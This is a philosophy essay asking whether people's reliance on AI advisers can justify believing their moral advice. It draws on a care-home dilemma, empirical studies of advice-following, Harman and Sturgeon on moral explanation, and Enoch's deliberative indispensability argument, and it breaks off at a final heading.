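# Whether reliance on AI advisers justifies belief in their normative judgements

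## What reliance on an AI adviser might justify believing

Many people now ask AI systems what they ought to do. Such a system is an AI adviser when the person asking uses its answer to decide. The answer usually reads like a normative judgement, that is, a judgement about what someone ought to do, what is right or wrong, or what there is reason to do or believe. Some people come to depend on these answers, and philosophers have a family of arguments that depending on something can justify believing in it. The best known is that we have good reason to believe in things like electrons, which nobody has seen, because our best explanations in physics need them. Whether dependence on an AI adviser could justify belief in its answers in a similar way is partly a question for epistemology, the theory of when beliefs are reasonable, and partly one for metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean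 and whether anything makes them true.

### The care-home case

Suppose a woman's father can no longer manage alone, but he has told her plainly that he does not want to go into a care home. She asks an AI adviser whether she may move him into one anyway, and it answers that she ought not to. She has asked it many such questions before and has come to rely on its answers. Reliance here means using an adviser's answers as input to one's decisions without checking each one independently.

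The woman is invented, but her question is ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what they themselves should do in roughly 38,000 of 639,000 conversations (about 6 per cent) with the company's own chatbot. Ethics and parenting each had a category, but health, careers, relationships and money made up three quarters of these conversations. A question about a father and a care home might well have been classed under health or relationships, so the ethics count probably understates how often people ask about right and wrong.

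Transcripts do not show what people do after the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom talked for twenty minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of these reported having followed its advice, and over 60 per cent did so when the stakes were high. These are self-reports, and 59.5 per cent of a control group that had chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, so part of the effect may be a general readiness to follow a chatbot's suggestions, or to say that one did.

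A person can follow advice once without depending on the adviser. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for, among other things, how far users handed their moral judgements over to the system. On their scale, reliance is mild if a user occasionally wants the system's opinion on a matter of values, moderate if the user regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user does so systematically and trusts no other ethical guidance. The woman's reliance is roughly moderate. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations, so they could easily have missed a habit like hers, which built up over months.

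### Three claims

If her reliance does justify her in believing something, there are three candidates for what that is. The existence claim is that there are normative truths. The attribution claim is that the adviser's output is, or expresses, a normative judgement. The truth claim is that the advice in this particular output is correct, which here means that she really ought not to move her father. It is easy to move from one claim to another without noticing, because we normally take all three for granted when we talk to a trusted friend.

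The existence claim is the most abstract, and metaethicists disagree about it. Realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, the woman's question has an answer that she and the adviser could both get wrong. Error theorists agree that moral claims are meant to state facts but hold that there are no such facts, so all moral claims are false. On their view the adviser's answer is false, and the answer that she ought to move him would have been false too. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe anything. On their view, saying that she ought not to move him roughly means expressing disapproval of moving him, which raises the question of whose disapproval an AI system's answer could express.

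The existence claim covers more than morality, since reasons for belief are also normative. Someone who thinks every moral claim is false may still think the evidence gives us reason to believe the earth is round. The care-home question, though, concerns truths about what to do.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue in *Artificial moral experts* that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts, and they deny that moral expertise has to rest on objective moral facts. They point out that music and film critics have standards for ranking judgements even if those judgements are subjective. That may be so, and it would give the woman a reason to prefer one adviser to another, but not a reason to think that either had found out what she ought to do, because on the subjectivist assumption there would be no such thing to find out.

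Even if realism is true and there is a fact about whether the woman may move her father, the attribution claim can still fail. If magnetic letters on a fridge door happened to spell "you ought not to move him", nobody would have judged anything. Philosophers dispute how much closer a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, comes to judging. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that current models produce text that looks like moral judgement without moral reasoning behind it, because they cannot work out for themselves which moral principles they should follow. If he is right, and if moral judgement requires reasoning of that sort, then the woman has been relying on a system that does not make moral judgements.

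Even if the attribution claim is also true and the adviser did make a judgement, the truth claim can still fail because the judgement may be wrong. The adviser may have given the father's stated wish too much weight now that he leaves the gas on, or the woman may never have mentioned the gas. Her sister could make the same mistake over the telephone, and no one would conclude that the sister had not made a judgement.

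The truth claim entails the existence claim, since a truth about what the woman ought to do is a normative truth. The attribution claim is independent of both. The truth claim could hold without it, because the fridge magnets might spell out the right answer by luck. The attribution claim could also hold without the existence claim. If error theory is correct, an adviser might still make genuine moral judgements, all of them false, as ours would be. So a good argument for one claim does not necessarily support another.

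The truth claim also concerns only the adviser's verdict, not its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The study measured the values of 121 people and showed each of them three AI advisers for a series of everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured but argued from a competing value, one argued from the person's own values to the opposite recommendation, and one matched on both. When participants chose which adviser to ask, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite course (40 per cent of choices). The consultations were imagined, and a questionnaire score is a rough guide to what someone values. Still, people evidently want more from an adviser than a verdict they are ready to believe. The woman might depend on her adviser because it identifies what is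 at stake between her and her father, even if she thinks its verdicts are wrong half the time.

### Good reasons and useful beliefs

When philosophers ask whether a belief is justified, they may be asking about epistemic justification, the kind of support that makes a belief reasonable as a view of what is true. They may instead be asking whether there is a practical reason for the belief, which is a reason to think that holding it would do some good.

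The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) describes a parent who comes home to a suspicious smell. Her teenage son says that he has taken up meditation and that the smell is only incense. She knows that their relationship will suffer badly if she comes to see him as a habitual drug user, so she has a practical reason to believe him, or at least to leave the question open. But the smell is evidence against his explanation, though not conclusive, and her fear for the relationship has no bearing on what he was burning.

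The same gap appears in pragmatic arguments for belief in God. Pascal's wager, the most famous example, recommends believing in God because of what one stands to gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* notes, such arguments aim to show that believing is rational, not that God exists.

The woman may have many practical reasons of this sort. If she believes the adviser, she can stop lying awake over the question, and she has something firm to say to the relatives who want the father's house sold. None of this bears on whether she ought to move him. She also cannot assume that she will benefit, since Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice from the AI brought no lasting gain in well-being over a casual chat about hobbies. Well-being is only one thing a person might want from advice, however.

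Her sense of having good grounds is not much of a guide either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people received advice on moral dilemmas, sometimes with an argument and sometimes without. They rated the advice with an argument as more plausible, yet it swayed their judgements no more than the bare advice did. The paper's proposed explanation is that people follow the advice and find it plausible afterwards. If the woman is like them, she would feel that the adviser had convinced her whether or not it had given her any reason. The question from here on is about epistemic justification, which neither the comfort of a belief nor the feeling of conviction supplies.

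### The argument from reliance

An indispensability argument tries to get from need to justified belief. Its general form is short:

1. There is a project that we cannot give up.
2. That project needs X.
3. So we are justified in believing in X.

The argument's form does not specify the project, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* makes clear. If the project is explaining what we observe, X might be electrons, and the argument becomes an inference to the best explanation, in which we conclude that a claim is true because it best explains the evidence. Philosophers have similarly argued that we should believe in numbers because science needs mathematics.

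Applied to AI advisers, the argument at issue runs roughly as follows:

1. We cannot avoid deliberating about what to do.
2. We cannot deliberate well without the AI adviser.
3. So we are justified in believing what it tells us.

Deliberation here means trying to work out what one ought to do, rather than picking an option arbitrarily. If the woman tossed a coin, she would be dropping her question without answering it. So the opening premise has some plausibility, at least for anyone who takes such questions seriously.

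The premise about the adviser depends heavily on the word "well". The woman could deliberate without the adviser, as people did until very recently, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what we can eliminate from what we can dispense with. A scientific theory can dispense with an entity only if what remains after removing it is still an attractive theory. By the same standard, the woman can dispense with the adviser only if she would think tolerably well without it. She probably would if she had a sensible sister and a good family doctor. However, Anthropic reports that some people told Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, and the alternative may be worse for them. It is therefore better to assess the premise for each person than to treat it as a claim about everyone.

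There is a more awkward gap before the conclusion. In the case of electrons, we end up believing in the same thing that the project needs. The premise about the adviser, however, is that deliberation needs a certain AI system, so the matching conclusion would be that the system exists, which the woman never doubted. To justify belief in its answers, the argument must also assume that the system could not help her deliberate well unless its answers were true, or at least mostly true. That is a substantial assumption, since a friend who always takes the opposite side can help someone think even though half of what he says may be wrong.

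We can distinguish four positions on the argument. On the first, only explanation counts, so we are justified in believing in ethical facts only if those facts, or whatever they reduce to, have a place in our best explanations of what we observe. McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, find this view in the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Richard Boyd. The second is David Enoch's view, in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, that the needs of deliberation can justify belief too, though he uses this to defend the existence claim and not the truth of anybody's advice. The third favours acceptance, which means treating a claim as a premise for action or reasoning whether or not one believes it. The woman could then act on the adviser's answer while leaving open whether it is true. On the fourth, the track-record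 view, she is justified in believing the answer only so far as she has evidence that the adviser gets such questions right, much as a man who trusts a DNA paternity test needs evidence that such tests are reliable. One can combine acceptance with the demand for a track record by acting on the adviser's answers for years while waiting to see whether they deserve belief.

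## The view that only explanation justifies belief

If only explanation justifies belief, the woman is justified in believing in a fact about what she ought to do only if that fact, or whatever it reduces to, helps to explain something we observe. How demanding this test is depends on what counts as helping to explain, which philosophers have debated most closely in the case of numbers.

### Numbers in science

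Nobody has ever seen a number, and numbers, if there are any, have no location and cause nothing. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam nevertheless argued that anyone who believes in electrons should believe in numbers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard version of their argument, which runs roughly:

1. We ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
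2. Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical entities.

Two doctrines support the opening premise. Quine's naturalism, which holds that science, including philosophy as a part of it, is our only guide to what exists, supports the word "only" in the premise. Confirmational holism, which holds that evidence confirms theories as wholes, supports the word "all". On this view, an experiment that confirms a theory of electrons also confirms the mathematics in the theory, so a physicist who accepted the electrons but rejected the numbers would be applying what Quine called a double standard.

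In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field denied that science needs mathematical entities. He argued that mathematics can be useful without being true, so long as it is conservative. A mathematical theory is conservative if, when we add it to any scientific theory that does not mention mathematical objects, every conclusion about the non-mathematical world that follows from the two together already follows from the scientific theory alone. Suppose the only things on a table are two apples and three pears. We can quickly conclude by arithmetic that there are five pieces of fruit. We could reach the same conclusion more slowly by pure logic, referring only to the individual pieces of fruit and the fact that each is different from the others.

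Field also had to show that a science without numbers would be worth having. He restated a large part of Newton's theory of gravitation using relations between points, such as one point lying between two others, instead of numerical distances. Much of physics remains to be restated, and philosophers still dispute whether anyone could do the same for quantum mechanics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. If Field's programme succeeds, we can justifiably use mathematics without believing any of it. Wright (1992), in *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects*, compares this with Bas van Fraassen's view that endorsing a physical theory commits us only to believing that it is correct about what we can observe.

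Finding just any theory without numbers would not have been enough to establish Field's result. The logician William Craig proved that if we can divide a theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, another theory has all the same observational consequences but uses only the observational terms. If "indispensable" meant "impossible to eliminate", electrons would therefore be dispensable too. So, as with the woman's adviser, we have to ask how well we could do without the thing, and a theory is good partly because it is simple and explains a lot.

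Penelope Maddy objects that even indispensability in this sense is not enough to justify belief. Scientists who study waves often assume that the water is infinitely deep, but they do not believe that it is. Partly for this reason, many philosophers now require explanatory indispensability, which means being needed by our best explanations of what we observe. Their usual example is a group of North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years. Some biologists think these lengths evolved because a prime-numbered cycle seldom coincides with the cycles of predators and competitors. A fact about prime numbers then seems to be part of the explanation. Critics reply that the number theory may only represent the biological facts that actually explain the cycle lengths, and moral explanations face the same kind of objection.

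### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman brought the explanatory test to ethics in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He describes a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, without conscious reasoning, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training partly explains this thought, but it is reasonable to add that a proton really did make the trail. If his training explained the thought just as well without the proton, the thought would not be evidence that a proton had passed.

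Suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. To explain your reaction, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the fire and your moral sensibility, which probably comes from your upbringing. According to Harman, we do not seem to need the assumption that burning the cat really is wrong.

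He allows that we can test moral principles against examples. The principle that five lives outweigh one looks right when a doctor can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is more badly hurt. It looks wrong when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man in Room 306 for his organs. He also allows that a principle about needless suffering might explain why burning the cat is wrong. But the principle does not seem to explain why you thought it was wrong, and your having that thought is the event that would have to count as evidence.

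The comparison with mathematics does not help justify moral beliefs either. We cannot perceive the number 12 or wrongness, but physicists appeal to arithmetic when they explain what they observe, while they never seem to appeal to wrongness.

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. We have plenty of evidence about the average American citizen, whom nobody has ever met, because facts about him consist in facts about actual citizens. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts that do explain observations. A good watch is one that does what watches are for, so its goodness may consist in things like keeping accurate time. Harman considers whether what someone ought to do could likewise be whatever serves the relevant interests. But interests conflict. The woman's father has an interest in staying in his own house and another in not blowing it up, and his daughter and neighbours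 have interests of their own. No one has a precise account of how these interests together determine what ought to be done, and Harman concludes that ethics remains problematic.

### Moral facts as explanations

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often explain things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his argument, which rests on a test for relevance. If a supposed fact is completely irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened even if the supposed fact had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. Sturgeon thinks moral facts are often relevant by this standard. Hitler would never have ordered the murder of the Jews of Europe if his character had not been depraved. If slavery had been less bad, the anti-slavery movement in the United States would have grown more slowly. If the children burning a cat had not been doing wrong, they would have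 been doing something else, and you would not have thought they were doing wrong.

The cat example relies on a principle most philosophers accept, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So to imagine the children doing no wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else. Some moral judgements still fail the test. A man who hates children, and who thinks that any child having fun must be doing something wrong, would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of what they did is not part of the explanation of his judgement.

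Harman could object that Sturgeon has changed too much at once, and that we should keep the children, the petrol and the cat's pain as they were and suppose only that the act was not wrong. You would then still have judged it wrong. Sturgeon accepts this but says that the physicist is no better off. If physics were wildly mistaken and the same vapour trail had appeared without a proton, the physicist would still have thought he saw one.

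But the parallel is weaker than it looks. Without the proton, we could not explain the trail, whereas taking away the wrongness but keeping the burning and the pain leaves nothing unexplained. Sturgeon's own version of the test is also rather easy to pass. If the barometer had not fallen this morning, there would probably have been no storm this afternoon, but its fall does not explain the storm. In the same way, wrongness might only accompany the cruelty that explains our judgement.

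Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this worry with Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard to do so. Her keeping her word already explains his belief, so her goodness seems to have nothing left to explain. But this argument may rule out too much. Harman himself points out that we say something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, even though a physicist could in principle describe the surface and the light without mentioning colours. The colour explanation is much simpler, and Harman takes that as a reason to keep believing in colours.

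He denies that moral explanations ever have this advantage, because he thinks citing people's moral views is always more accurate. That seems right about the cat, but it is less convincing about slavery. People came to oppose slavery because of floggings, families sold apart and a lifetime of unpaid work, and the movement might well have grown much as it did even if any one of these had been absent. Saying that it grew because slavery was unjust identifies what these things had in common. It also begins to explain why people's moral views changed, whereas citing those views leaves the change unexplained.

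This defence works best if the injustice of slavery consists in facts such as the floggings and forced separations. That is a form of moral naturalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes as the view that moral facts are natural facts, usually meaning the kind we learn about through scientific methods. Sturgeon is a naturalist of this sort, although he does not think we must be able to restate moral claims in non-moral words.

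The defence is much less helpful to a robust realist such as David Enoch, who holds that there are objective normative truths that neither depend on our attitudes nor reduce to natural facts. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, observes that on this view normative properties almost certainly cause nothing. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, urges non-naturalist realists to stay open to the possibility that moral properties have a causal role. They would still need to explain how, and until they do, Sturgeon's reply mainly helps naturalists.

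### What explains the adviser's answer

The sentence on the woman's screen, that she ought not to move her father, is an observable event like the physicist's thought, so we can ask what explains it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, which probably includes nursing textbooks, legal judgments, advice columns and family arguments. People then rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers the raters prefer more likely. Many developers also use other models to apply written standards for how the system should behave, which people chose. The sentence also depends on the prompt, which contains what the woman typed and any standing instructions from the company.

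An engineer could add a great deal of detail to this rough list of causes, but she would not need to add that the woman really ought not to move her father. An error theorist and a realist who both studied the text, the ratings and the prompt would disagree about whether the answer was true, but they would have no reason to predict different answers. If the system's job were instead to label proton tracks in cloud chamber photographs, a proton would have made the trail in the photograph and would therefore be part of the explanation of the label.

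The list so far gives only the more immediate causes of the adviser's answer, which may make its position seem worse than that of the person who saw the cat. If the woman asked the same system whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, it would say yes, and the immediate causes would again be text, ratings and a prompt, with no water among them either. Yet the behaviour of water is plainly part of the full explanation, because people boiled water at high altitudes, measured its temperature and wrote down what they found. So we also have to ask what explains the text.

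### Moral facts at one remove

Sturgeon's argument suggests an answer. If moral facts help to explain the human judgements in the training text, they also indirectly help to explain the output. For example, if the injustice of slavery helps to explain why people turned against it, then it also helps to explain the huge literature condemning slavery, and therefore why an AI adviser condemns it too.

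Suppose care homes have a similar history. When families moved old people into them against their will, many of those people grieved and declined, and many of the families regretted it. Relatives wrote about this, and nurses and lawyers came to give more weight to a competent adult's refusal. Suppose also that such harms are part of what makes it wrong to override that refusal. If overriding it had been harmless and permissible, people would have written different things, and the adviser would probably have given a different answer. The general moral fact would then pass Sturgeon's test.

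This is the best reply to the explanatory challenge, but it cannot be stronger than the argument about human judgements on which it depends. If psychology and upbringing fully explain what people wrote about care homes, passing their writing through a language model will not make moral facts any more necessary to explain the model's judgements.

A robust realist has a particular problem here, because on that view the moral facts probably had no influence on the writers. Enoch has another way to explain why our normative beliefs might match the truth. As Faraci describes it, he proposes that survival is good and that evolution pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive. Evolution would then have steered them towards beliefs about something that really is good, although neither the beliefs nor the truths caused the other. One could extend this to an adviser trained on what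 their descendants wrote. But the proposal assumes that survival is good and then explains a match. It does not show that we need normative truths to explain why anyone, or any machine, produced a given sentence.

If the reply succeeds and moral facts do help to explain the text, that would support the existence claim. But almost all of the support would come from the human judgements, not from the adviser. Sturgeon's argument about slavery would be just as good without AI advisers.

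The reply gives much less support to the truth claim about this particular answer. The people who wrote the training text had never heard of the woman's father. Moral facts about other families, or about refusals in general, may have influenced what they wrote, but the fact that she ought not to move this man could not have. That fact, or whatever makes it true, can affect the answer only through what she types. If she did not mention that he leaves the gas on, the adviser would have given the same answer whether or not the gas made it permissible to move him. By Sturgeon's own test, the truth about her father is then irrelevant to the answer, just as the truth about the children was irrelevant to the man who hated children.

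If she did mention the gas, whether the truth makes a difference to the answer is an empirical question. We would have to find out whether the answer changes when the morally important details change, and whether it stays the same when she only rewords the question. The general account of moral facts and human writing doesn't settle this for her case.

Moral facts also cannot explain everything in the training text. The money people made from slavery explains many of their long defences of it better than any moral truth does. Raters may prefer an answer because it is true, but also because it is kind, well written or close to what they already thought. The adviser's training draws on both the text and these preferences, so even if moral facts helped to shape some of its answers, the woman cannot infer that they helped to shape this one.

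She should also be careful about counting the adviser's answer as an extra independent opinion. If the adviser answers that a parent's refusal deserves respect because ten thousand people wrote that, its answer adds no separate support to theirs. She has not read what those people wrote, so she may still learn roughly what others think. But that would not settle whether they were right, which is the question Harman and Sturgeon were already arguing about.

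None of this shows that the answer is false. In *Debunking and Dispensability*, Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that we undermine a moral belief merely by explaining, without assuming the belief is true, how people came to hold it. If he is right, and the woman already had a good reason to think she ought not to move her father, a complete causal history of the sentence on her screen would not take that reason away. But this does not help much if she is relying on the adviser, because then she needs the sentence to be evidence, and a history that doesn't discredit it is not enough to make it evidence.

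Even if the best explanation of such answers is that the system makes moral judgements, those judgements might be wrong.

### A rule about belief

A realist can respond by applying the rule "Believe only what explanation needs" to itself. The Quine–Putnam argument begins with a claim about what we ought to believe, and this rule is also a norm, though one about belief rather than conduct. We can therefore ask what observation its truth helps to explain. Some philosophers follow the rule, but their education and taste for tidy theories seem to explain that quite well, whether or not the rule is correct. If so, anyone who accepts the rule has to conclude that belief in it is unjustified.

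This is a good objection to someone who rejects moral truths simply because they are normative, since that person appears to rely on a normative truth. But it does little to answer the woman's question. Even if it succeeds completely, it establishes only that there are truths about what we have reason to believe, and someone could accept those while still denying that there are any truths about what to do.

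A defender of the rule can treat good rules as Harman treats good watches. Perhaps a good rule for forming beliefs is simply one that does its job, which is to give us true beliefs and keep out false ones. Whether a rule does this is a natural fact, which might help explain why people who follow the rule make better predictions. The rule would then pass its own test. But this defender has little ground to object when a moral naturalist treats "she ought not to move him" the same way. Also, to know that the rule keeps out only false beliefs, we would need another way to find out whether the excluded beliefs are false. And inference to the best explanation itself needs a justification.

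One can also hold the rule without claiming that it is true. Harman mentions a moderate kind of nihilism on which moral judgements express feelings or work like commands, and the command "Close the door!" does not have to explain anything to be acceptable. One could treat "believe only what explanation needs" as a command of that kind, or as a policy one has adopted. This is consistent, but it weakens the rule as a criticism of other people, because if the woman has a different policy, she has not made a mistake about what there is reason to believe.

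The defender's remaining answer is to exempt the rule from itself by saying that it governs beliefs about what the world contains, not the standards we use to find out. This is somewhat plausible, because nobody can inquire without standards. But the defender would then be accepting a norm because inquiry needs it, not because it explains anything we observe. Enoch argues that we should accept the norms that deliberation needs on the same basis, so a defender who makes this exception for inquiry needs a reason not to make it for deliberation.

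## The view that needs of deliberation also justify belief

David Enoch thinks no such reason exists. He concedes that our best explanations of what we observe do not need irreducibly normative truths (those that do not reduce to natural facts), but he holds that we cannot deliberate without them. In his doctoral dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), he called this kind of indispensability just as respectable as the explanatory kind. He developed the argument in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, and its fullest version is in chapter 3 of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He challenges anyone who believes in electrons because they help explain what we observe to say why explanation should matter more than deliberation. The woman with the ailing father wants a right answer because she has to decide what to do about him, not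 because it would explain something.

### Enoch's argument

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument of the book, which runs roughly:

1. We are epistemically justified in believing in anything that is instrumentally indispensable to an intrinsically indispensable project, and its indispensability is what justifies us.
2. Deliberation is an intrinsically indispensable project.
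3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are epistemically justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

A project is intrinsically indispensable if it is rationally non-optional, meaning that giving it up is not rationally acceptable. Golf is not intrinsically indispensable, since nobody is irrational for giving it up. McPherson and Plunkett point out that in the 2007 paper, being stuck with a project was enough to make it indispensable, but in the book it is not. This change seems to be an improvement. Creatures could be designed so that they cannot stop counting blades of grass, and it is hard to see how the needs of such a pointless project could justify them in believing anything.

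Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if eliminating it would undermine, or at least greatly reduce, whatever reason we had to engage in the project. Enoch distinguishes this from a mere enabling condition. Scientists cannot do research without sleep, but sleep is not what makes research worth doing, so the fact that they need it gives us no special reason to believe in sleep. The definition resembles the test for whether a scientific theory can dispense with an entity.

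### Deliberating and picking

The premise that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths rests on a contrast between deliberating and picking. Someone who wants cereal and faces a shelf of identical packets just picks one, without trying to get anything right. Enoch's example of deliberation is someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. This person could also just pick, perhaps by tossing a coin, but while he deliberates he is trying to find the choice that makes most sense. It feels to him as though one answer is better than the other, and as though which one is better does not depend on how his deliberation turns out.

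Enoch concludes that to deliberate is to try to eliminate arbitrariness by discovering normative reasons, and that anyone who does this commits himself to there being such reasons. If the man became convinced that nothing counted in favour of either career, he would have no more reason to agonise over them than over the cereal. By Enoch's definition, normative reasons are therefore instrumentally indispensable to his deliberation, because it would be pointless without them.

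So far this supports only the existence of normative truths of some kind. To show that facts about what we want could not meet the needs of deliberation, Enoch appeals to how desires look to the person who has them. An observer might explain everything the woman does by her desires. She wants her father to be safe, she wants him not to hate her, and she wants her weekends back. But when she deliberates, she knows that these are merely her desires. She can ask whether each gives her a reason to act, and finding out which is strongest would not answer that question.

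The rest of the case is an argument by elimination. In a later chapter of the book, Enoch rejects the main theories meant to make sense of deliberation with less metaphysics. Faraci observes that most of the support for this premise comes from that chapter.

### Methods we cannot do without

The premise that takes us from need to justified belief is the most ambitious of the three. Enoch supports it with a general claim about our most fundamental ways of forming beliefs, which he and the philosopher Joshua Schechter had worked out in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008). The paper begins with a familiar puzzle about how such methods are justified. We are justified in using some methods because other methods support them. Someone who relies on a thermometer should already have reason to think it is accurate, and an AI adviser seems more like a thermometer than like eyesight.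 Other methods are basic, meaning that they support the rest and nothing further supports them. Plausible examples are perception, memory, elementary logic and inference to the best explanation. If we argue that inference to the best explanation must be reliable because its enormous success in science would otherwise be a mystery, we are using that same method to defend it.

Enoch and Schechter accept that justification has to stop somewhere, but they point out that a person could also treat wishful thinking as basic, or a rule they call Inference to the Third Worst Explanation. We are surely not justified in using those, and it would be odd if nothing explained why our own methods are different. Having evidence that our methods are reliable cannot be the explanation. A small child is justified in believing her eyes although she has no opinion about how reliable they are, and anyone who did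 have evidence would have needed some method to acquire it.

Their answer is that we are justified in relying on a basic method if a project we may not abandon has no chance of success without it. More exactly, there must be a project in which a thinker is rationally required to engage, and the method must meet two conditions:

- it is possible for the thinker to succeed in the project by using the method;
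- it is impossible for the thinker to succeed in the project if the method is ineffective, that is, if she cannot succeed by using it.

The method then has prima facie justification, so she is justified in using it unless something counts against doing so. She does not have to know any of this herself. Success requires only achieving enough of the project's aims to make it worthwhile.

Enoch and Schechter borrow an illustration from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science. A blind man is lost in the mountains and finds a path with his stick. He doesn't know whether the path leads to safety or over a precipice, but feeling his way along it is his only hope, so it would be foolish not to try. Reichenbach concluded only that the man has a practical justification for following the path. Enoch and Schechter make the stronger claim that the justification is epistemic when the project is rationally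 required and the method is basic.

Perception illustrates the account. The project is to find our way about and learn enough about our surroundings to act sensibly. We can succeed by using our senses, even though they are poor at detecting very small or distant things. If our senses were hopeless, we could not succeed in any other way, because creatures like us need them even to read a map or ask for directions. So perception meets both conditions, although none of us can prove that we are not dreaming. Mystical contemplation may reveal everything at once in some remote possible world, but Enoch and Schechter set such worlds aside because their account concerns what we can do with the constitutions we have.

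In the case of induction, the project is to predict what will happen, which we must do to plan. Enumerative induction is the rule of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do so too. Induction may succeed or fail, depending on whether nature goes on as it has, but Reichenbach argued that if any method of prediction works, enumerative induction will work as well, at least in the very long run. For instance, if a fortune-teller's predictions kept coming true, we could learn by induction to trust her.

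Later philosophers showed that Reichenbach's reasoning applies equally well to infinitely many rival rules. Enoch and Schechter accept that someone who followed a rule only slightly different from ours would also be prima facie justified. Their account does not justify the use of more eccentric rules, because no one could succeed by following them. Imagine a community that reasons by counter-induction, so that its members expect the next loaf to poison them because no loaf ever has. They may depend on this rule so completely that they have no hope if it fails, but the account does not justify them, because they have no hope if they follow it either. A counterexample to the account would have to be a rule that people could succeed with but that is too eccentric for anyone to be justified in using, and Enoch and Schechter doubt that there is one.

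Enoch and Schechter argue similarly about deliberation. They suggest that it matters because it lets us shape our lives by what we think valuable, instead of being pushed around by circumstances. This would have little value if what we thought best had no connection with what really was best. They argue that we can hope to learn what is best only if our normative intuitions are at least reasonably reliable, and that we are therefore prima facie justified in relying on at least some of them.

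The account is attractive, partly because it gives a single explanation of why we may trust things as different as eyesight and logic. The main objection to both the account and Enoch's first premise is that the needs of a project may not be a reason to think anything true. His two premises about deliberation have separate difficulties.

### Whether deliberation is optional

Suppose the woman is so tired of her question that she considers giving up deliberation about everything, not only about her father. Enoch says that this is not a rationally acceptable option, but he says little about why and admits in a footnote that he does not know what more to say. Enoch and Schechter suspect that there may be nothing more to say. On their view, rational requirement may be a basic normative status that we cannot explain in more fundamental normative terms. They offer instead the intuition that something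 has gone badly wrong with a thinker like us who never deliberates, plans or tries to understand the world.

Most people will probably share that intuition, but Faraci points out that it is awkward for Enoch to rely on it. Enoch is well known for objecting to constitutivism, the view that we can derive what we ought to do from what it takes to be an agent. He says that even if every agent must follow certain norms, we can still ask why we should be agents. In the same way, we can ask why we should deliberate. If Enoch answers that we rationally ought to, he assumes a normative truth in an argument meant to show that there are normative truths. Faraci does not claim to have worked this objection out fully.

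The circularity weakens Enoch's argument less than one might expect, because naturalists and expressivists also think that people ought to give some thought to what they do. They disagree with him about how to understand that claim, so he can use it as a premise without begging the question against them. He can't use it against a thorough error theorist, who rejects every normative claim, but she must also reject the claim that we ought to look for good explanations.

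Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, offers a more informative answer. Someone who wants to find out which shops near their home sell lion's mane mushrooms has to decide whether to try the farmers' market, how to travel there, and what to do when a car accident blocks the road. Eating and sleeping merely make it possible for us to inquire, but Kelley argues that deliberation is part of what it is to be a successful inquirer, at least for creatures with bodies and limited powers. Some inquiries are easy enough that we don't need to deliberate, but someone who always found the truth without deliberating would have to be luckier than any of us is.

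Kelley's main purpose is to connect deliberation with truth, but the argument is also a good reply to anyone who thinks that inquiry is compulsory and deliberation is optional. However, the deliberation that inquiry needs is mostly about means, such as how to get to the market. A person could be very good at that and never ask whether her aims were worth having, so the argument may defend only a modest form of deliberation.

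Enoch anticipated this problem. If we define deliberation thickly, so that it includes a search for truths independent of anyone's desires, it obviously needs such truths, but it is less obvious that giving it up would be irrational. If we define it thinly, as working out what to do, it is much harder to give up, but it may not need those truths. He needs a definition in between on which both premises are true.

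### Sandwiches for the journey

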